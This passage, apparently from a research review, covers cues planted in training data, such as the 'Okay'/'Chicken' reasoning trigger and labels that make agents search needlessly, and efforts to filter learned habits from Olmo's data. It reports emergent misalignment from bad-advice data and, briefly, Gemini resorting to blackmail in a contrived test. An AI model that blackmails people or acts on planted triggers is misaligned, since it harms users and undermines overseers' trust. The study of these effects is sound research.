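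## Cues planted in training data, and attempts to filter out known habits

Researchers can check whether a remedy does more than raise test scores by planting a cue in the training data or deciding in advance which habit a trained model should lose.

### Nine planted patterns

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted nine patterns in data for three tasks: answering questions about a passage, solving school mathematics problems, and writing text under constraints such as a maximum sentence length. Each pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the examples. Six patterns attached an irrelevant feature, such as a date or the word "number", to the good responses. The other three narrowed the data. In one, every correct answer to a mathematics problem was between 1 and 5 because the researchers added a final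 step such as dividing by 20.

They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters in three ways. SFT copies the good responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ to the same problem x and minimises

−log σ( β [ log (π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) ] ),

where π₀ is the model before this training, β is a constant and σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The loss falls when training favours the preferred response over the rejected one more than π₀ did. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs no pairs. It labels each response good or bad and makes it more or less probable accordingly. If all the preferred responses contain a date and none of the rejected ones do, a model can lower the DPO loss just by favouring dates.

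The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three model sizes, with the pattern in 10% and then in 90% of the examples.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, good answers contain a certain word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Passages, good answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Passages, answers only in the last 70% of the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
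| Passages, the good answer is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Mathematics, good solutions contain a certain word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Mathematics, answers between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Writing, good responses use a tiny vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

On the other two writing patterns, most models scored close to zero at both strengths, so those results say little.

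Irrelevant words and dates did almost no harm, but "no answer" did a lot. Under SFT, it harmed the largest model most, lowering its score from 47.2% to 7.0%. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere, since SFT did better on passages and the preference methods on mathematics.

DPO may appear robust only because it changed the models very little. Models trained with DPO averaged between 28.4% and 31.1% on passage questions, whatever the pattern. SFT made three passes through the data at nearly seven times DPO's learning rate, while DPO made one pass. Scores for the models before training would have helped to show whether DPO was robust or the models had learned little.

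Accuracy is also an indirect measure of whether a model picked up the planted feature, because an answer can include a needless date and still be right. SFT does not use the rejected responses, so an SFT model can only learn to write dates more often, not to use them to tell good answers from bad ones.

### Making "Chicken" start the reasoning

Some cues affect how a model works on a problem without revealing anything about the answer. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, studied such a cue in Olmo-3-7B, an open model with public training data. Starting the base model's response with a paragraph break and "Okay" raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 42% to 78%. A version trained with RL scored 75% without the cue.

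RL seems to have taught the model mainly to start its responses this way. The base model scored 77.7% when it continued openings written by the RL model, while the RL model scored 43.7% when it continued the base model's openings.

"Okay" also opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data, which is used between general pre-training and fine-tuning. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the cue's effect comes from those traces. People also say "Okay, so" before thinking aloud in conversation, so the word's meaning might matter. How often a word opens the traces is a poor guide to how well it works as a cue. "Hmm" opens only 13 of the 148,607 traces, but it worked nearly as well as "Okay" in a shorter training run.

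To test the cause, Wang and colleagues edited the data and retrained the model. All the runs started from the same checkpoint and used the same settings, data order and random seed. One run used the original mix of 10 billion tokens. For another, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. For a third, they also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in a collection of short questions and answers. Because the runs differed only in these edits, any differences between the trained models must come from the edits or from chance variation in training. A correlation in the original data could not rule out other causes.

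They repeated the experiment with SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model, after raising the share of reasoning traces in its data from 0.55% to 10%. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy in percent.

| Model and supplied opening | Original data | "Okay" renamed "Chicken" | Renamed, and "Okay" put before questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, none | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Olmo, "Okay" | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| Olmo, "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
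| SmolLM3, none | 9.5 | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| SmolLM3, "Okay" | 25.1 | 25.9 | 2.4 |
| SmolLM3, "Chicken" | 1.4 | 25.8 | 26.1 |

Before the edit, "Chicken" led Olmo to abandon an algebra problem and make up one about chicken nuggets. After the edit, the model continued "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. It still described a chicken as a bird when asked for a definition. Accuracy after "Chicken" rose from 18.2% to 76.9% with Olmo's full mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens, but rose less, from 1.1% to 11.7%, with SmolLM3's original share of traces.

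Removing "okay" from the mid-training data did not disable the old cue. The cue had already improved accuracy at the end of pre-training, and nothing in the renamed data contradicted what the model had learned. It stopped working only when the edited data gave the word a different use, before short questions, and even this change did not carry over to every position. In SmolLM3, "Okay" scored 2.4% after a paragraph break but 25.0% after the marker that opens a reasoning section, where the edited data had not given it a new use.

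As a side effect, the renaming also raised Olmo's accuracy without a supplied opening from 13.8% to 23.3%, and Wang and colleagues have not established why. The cue matters much less in fully trained models, adding 1.6 points to Olmo's instruction-following version and nothing to its reasoning version.

Instructions can gain their effect in a similar way. After Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data, the instruction "Think duck duck goose" raised accuracy to 16.5%, compared with 6.4% for a model trained on the original data. The model trained on the edited data still reached 14.9% with "Think step by step", so that instruction kept its effect too.

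### A label that triggers a web search

A cue can also change which tool an agent uses. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where running Python code helps. In some runs they added a label such as "[REFERENCE]" to every factual question, and in others a label such as "[CODE]" to every mathematics problem. The labels carried no information about whether a question needed a tool.

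They then tested each agent on the same questions with and without the label. The measure of the shortcut is the difference

Δ = (share of tool calls with the label) − (share without it),

on questions for which the tool is no use. This table gives the shares of searches on mathematics problems, in percent, for agents that had trained with the cue on factual questions.

| Cue | DeepMath, with / without | GSM8K, with / without |
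|---|---|---|
| A label resembling a web index entry | 22.6 / 2.7 | 40.1 / 0.9 |
| "[REFERENCE]" | 9.5 / 1.8 | 21.3 / 1.2 |
| An instruction to put the answer between tags | 23.4 / 1.7 | 9.5 / 0.0 |

The web index label raised the rate of needless searches on GSM8K by 39.2 percentage points. Agents trained without the cues showed increases of at most 1.8 points. Accuracy often changed much less than behaviour. On GSM8K, the agent trained with the web index label scored 83.0% with it and 84.4% without it, so a developer who checked only final answers could easily have missed the searches.

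The code labels had almost no such effect. The largest increase in Python calls on factual questions was 5.2 points, and an agent trained without that label had an increase of 4.1 points.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agent had learned. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on the DeepMath problems stayed between 45% and 50%. They argue that a cue can become associated with a tool only if the agent has learned to use that tool well.

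The code labels might instead have been weaker cues, so the researchers swapped the labels between the tasks. Search labels on mathematics problems raised Python calls by at most 2.2 points. Code labels on factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned to search. A strong shortcut therefore seems to require both progress on the task and a label whose meaning fits the tool.

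"Progress" describes the evidence better than "competence", the word Yang and colleagues use, because the model was already competent at mathematics before training, when it solved about 90% of GSM8K problems. RL strengthens choices that lead to reward, and because the model improved little on DeepMath, training may have done little to strengthen the choice of Python. The two tasks also differ in other ways, and each setting had only one training run.

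The effect also depended on how strongly the cue was correlated with factual questions. With the instruction about answer tags as the cue, searches on DeepMath rose by 21.7 points when all the questions carrying it were factual, by 11.7 points when 80% were, and not at all when 70% were. Yang and colleagues suggest a threshold, though single runs aren't enough to locate it precisely.

Their remedy changes the reward rather than the questions. A language model judges whether each tool call was necessary, and each needless call subtracts 0.5 from the reward. A correct answer reached with two needless searches earns 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. This reduced the effect of the cues to at most 0.3 points without lowering accuracy on mathematics. A test on factual questions would show whether the penalty also discourages necessary searches.

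### Filtering out seven habits

These experiments planted a cue and measured its effect. Rosser and Lee, in a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, worked in the other direction. They chose habits that Olmo-3-7B seemed to acquire during fine-tuning and tried to remove them by filtering its training data:

- using bold text and other structured formatting;
- presenting both sides of a question;
- referring to ethical theories such as utilitarianism;
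- leaning towards politically liberal answers;
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese government;
- telling users that their feelings are valid;
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user.

To keep the cost down, they fine-tuned the mid-trained model on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the developers' own instruction data. For each habit, they scored every example by how much it seemed to contribute. They used four kinds of score:

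- A language model read the example and rated it from −5 to 5.
- A probe, which is a simple classifier, looked for a pattern in the network's internal values that distinguished responses with the habit from responses without it.
- An activation score compared how fine-tuning had shifted those internal values on the example and on questions that bring out the habit.
- EK-FAC, a gradient-based method, estimated how much the example had influenced the model's responses.

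They removed the highest-scoring 10% of examples, or 25% in another round, and trained a new model on the rest. They compared it with a model trained after removing the same number of examples at random.

For every habit except refusal, targeted removal generally did no better than random removal. Only about 50 of the 25,000 examples (0.2%) contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings". Yet the model's responses called feelings valid just as often after the removal of 2,500 examples chosen to prevent it.

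Fine-tuning largely failed in the run where one filter seemed to stop the model from mentioning ethical theories, and the model behaved like the mid-trained one on every other habit too. A drop in one habit is therefore weak evidence that filtering succeeded unless the model still works as an assistant.

Bold text was the easiest habit to locate, so Rosser and Lee also deleted the bold formatting marks from the training examples and kept the rest of the text. This did not reduce the number of answers in which the trained model used bold. This is their most surprising result and the one that most needs replication, since it could depend on the test questions and on which examples they edited.

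### Did the scores find the right examples?

A filter can fail because it removes the wrong examples. To check this, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, then used each score to choose half of the mixture to remove. Training on such advice can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

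| Examples removed by | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation score | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language model | 97.3% | 0.00% |

Three of the scores clearly worked here, so the failure on the seven habits was not simply due to useless scores. But this test was much easier, because half of the examples were responsible for the behavior, all of those came from one source, and the filter could remove that many examples. This doesn't show that the scores can find a weak influence spread over thousands of ordinary conversations.

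The weak result for EK-FAC is consistent with other work on gradient-based scores. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned Olmo on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered this to 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The scores reflected real differences between examples, but fine-tuning on only the low-scoring examples still produced a misaligned model.

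### Taught, or already there

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. The influence may be spread so thinly over the data that no small set of examples is responsible. Or the model may have learned the habits before fine-tuning, as part of how an assistant behaves, and any training that turns it into an assistant may bring them out.

Rosser and Lee favour the explanation that the model already had the habits before fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned it only on programming problems, it still showed most of them, including the liberal lean and the tendency to present both sides. Starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay, " also moved its behaviour towards that of the fine-tuned model. Wang and colleagues had found that the same word brings out reasoning in a model of the same family. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a version that had skipped mid-training, filtering worked somewhat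 better, especially against the habit of telling users that their feelings are valid.

Refusal is an exception, but one consistent with this account. It did not increase after training on programming alone, and "Okay, " did not bring it out. Adding the examples most associated with refusal to the programming data brought it back, which is good evidence that those examples teach it. The habit of telling users that their feelings are valid fits less well, because another test suggested that fine-tuning had taught it, yet filtering failed to remove it from the mid-trained model.

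The experiment used only a 1% sample of the instruction data, which also makes the results harder to interpret. The fine-tuned model gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the developers' full version and 14.5% before fine-tuning. Some of the apparent change in a habit may therefore reflect a change in how often the model answered as an assistant. The full data might also teach some habits more strongly than the sample does.

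If a habit's influence is spread over many examples, removing the highest-scoring ones would fail even if the scores were perfect. Suppose that any 5,000 of the 25,000 examples are enough to produce the habit. Removing the 6,250 with the highest scores still leaves 18,750. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case, in which a model picks up another model's preference for an animal by training on lists of numbers the other model generated. Removing whole lists according to gradient-based scores had almost no reliable effect in Olmo. Ignoring selected tokens during training usually worked better, probably because the influence was concentrated in a few tokens scattered over many lists.

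### Replacing responses instead of removing them

Researchers at Google DeepMind reached a similar negative result for Gemini in 2026, but they found that changing which models wrote the training responses did work. They studied Gemini's tendencies to doubt that the year is 2026 and to resort to blackmail in a contrived test. They fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's data, with responses from either a newer Gemini model or the models that had supplied Olmo's original responses. Only the Gemini responses produced the two tendencies.

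In 734 of the prompts, at least one of the two responses mentioned a date. Using the original responses for these prompts and Gemini's for all the others removed the doubts about the year. Dropping the 734 prompts instead had almost no effect. The results for blackmail were similar when the prompts singled out were the 540 where a response involved role-play.

A plausible reason is that dropping a prompt leaves the model without guidance on how to respond to it, so the remaining Gemini responses determine what it does. A replacement response gives the model an example of the contrary behaviour. Similarly, the "Okay" cue still worked when the word was removed from the data but stopped working once the word had a new use. Replacement doesn't always work, though. Deleting the bold formatting from Olmo's examples didn't remove the habit, possibly because the rest of each edited response still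 came from the same model.

### Habits of style and shortcuts to an answer

Using bold text is a habit of style, and an answer can be right with or without it. The "altogether" rule is a shortcut that determines the answer itself. Searching the web because of a label falls between the two, since the label determines an action that may or may not affect the answer.

The failure of filtering to remove habits is therefore only limited evidence that it won't remove shortcuts. A shortcut gives wrong answers on exceptions, so training on balanced data, which include exceptions, discourages it. Removing examples of a habit may leave no examples that discourage the habit. Many shortcuts also come from the fine-tuning data, like the one that Shin and colleagues' video model learned despite blind filtering.

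In other respects, shortcuts may be harder to filter out. A language model can recognise a response full of bold text by reading it, but an addition problem containing "altogether" has nothing wrong with it. The leak exists only across the whole dataset, so scoring examples one at a time would miss it. The z-test would be more useful because it uses all the examples together.

The negative result is most relevant to shortcuts that a model learned in earlier training, or that many features of the data support at once, as in SimpleLogic. A more direct test would be to plant a shortcut to the answer in a broad set of instruction data and then try to remove it with the scores that Rosser and Lee used.
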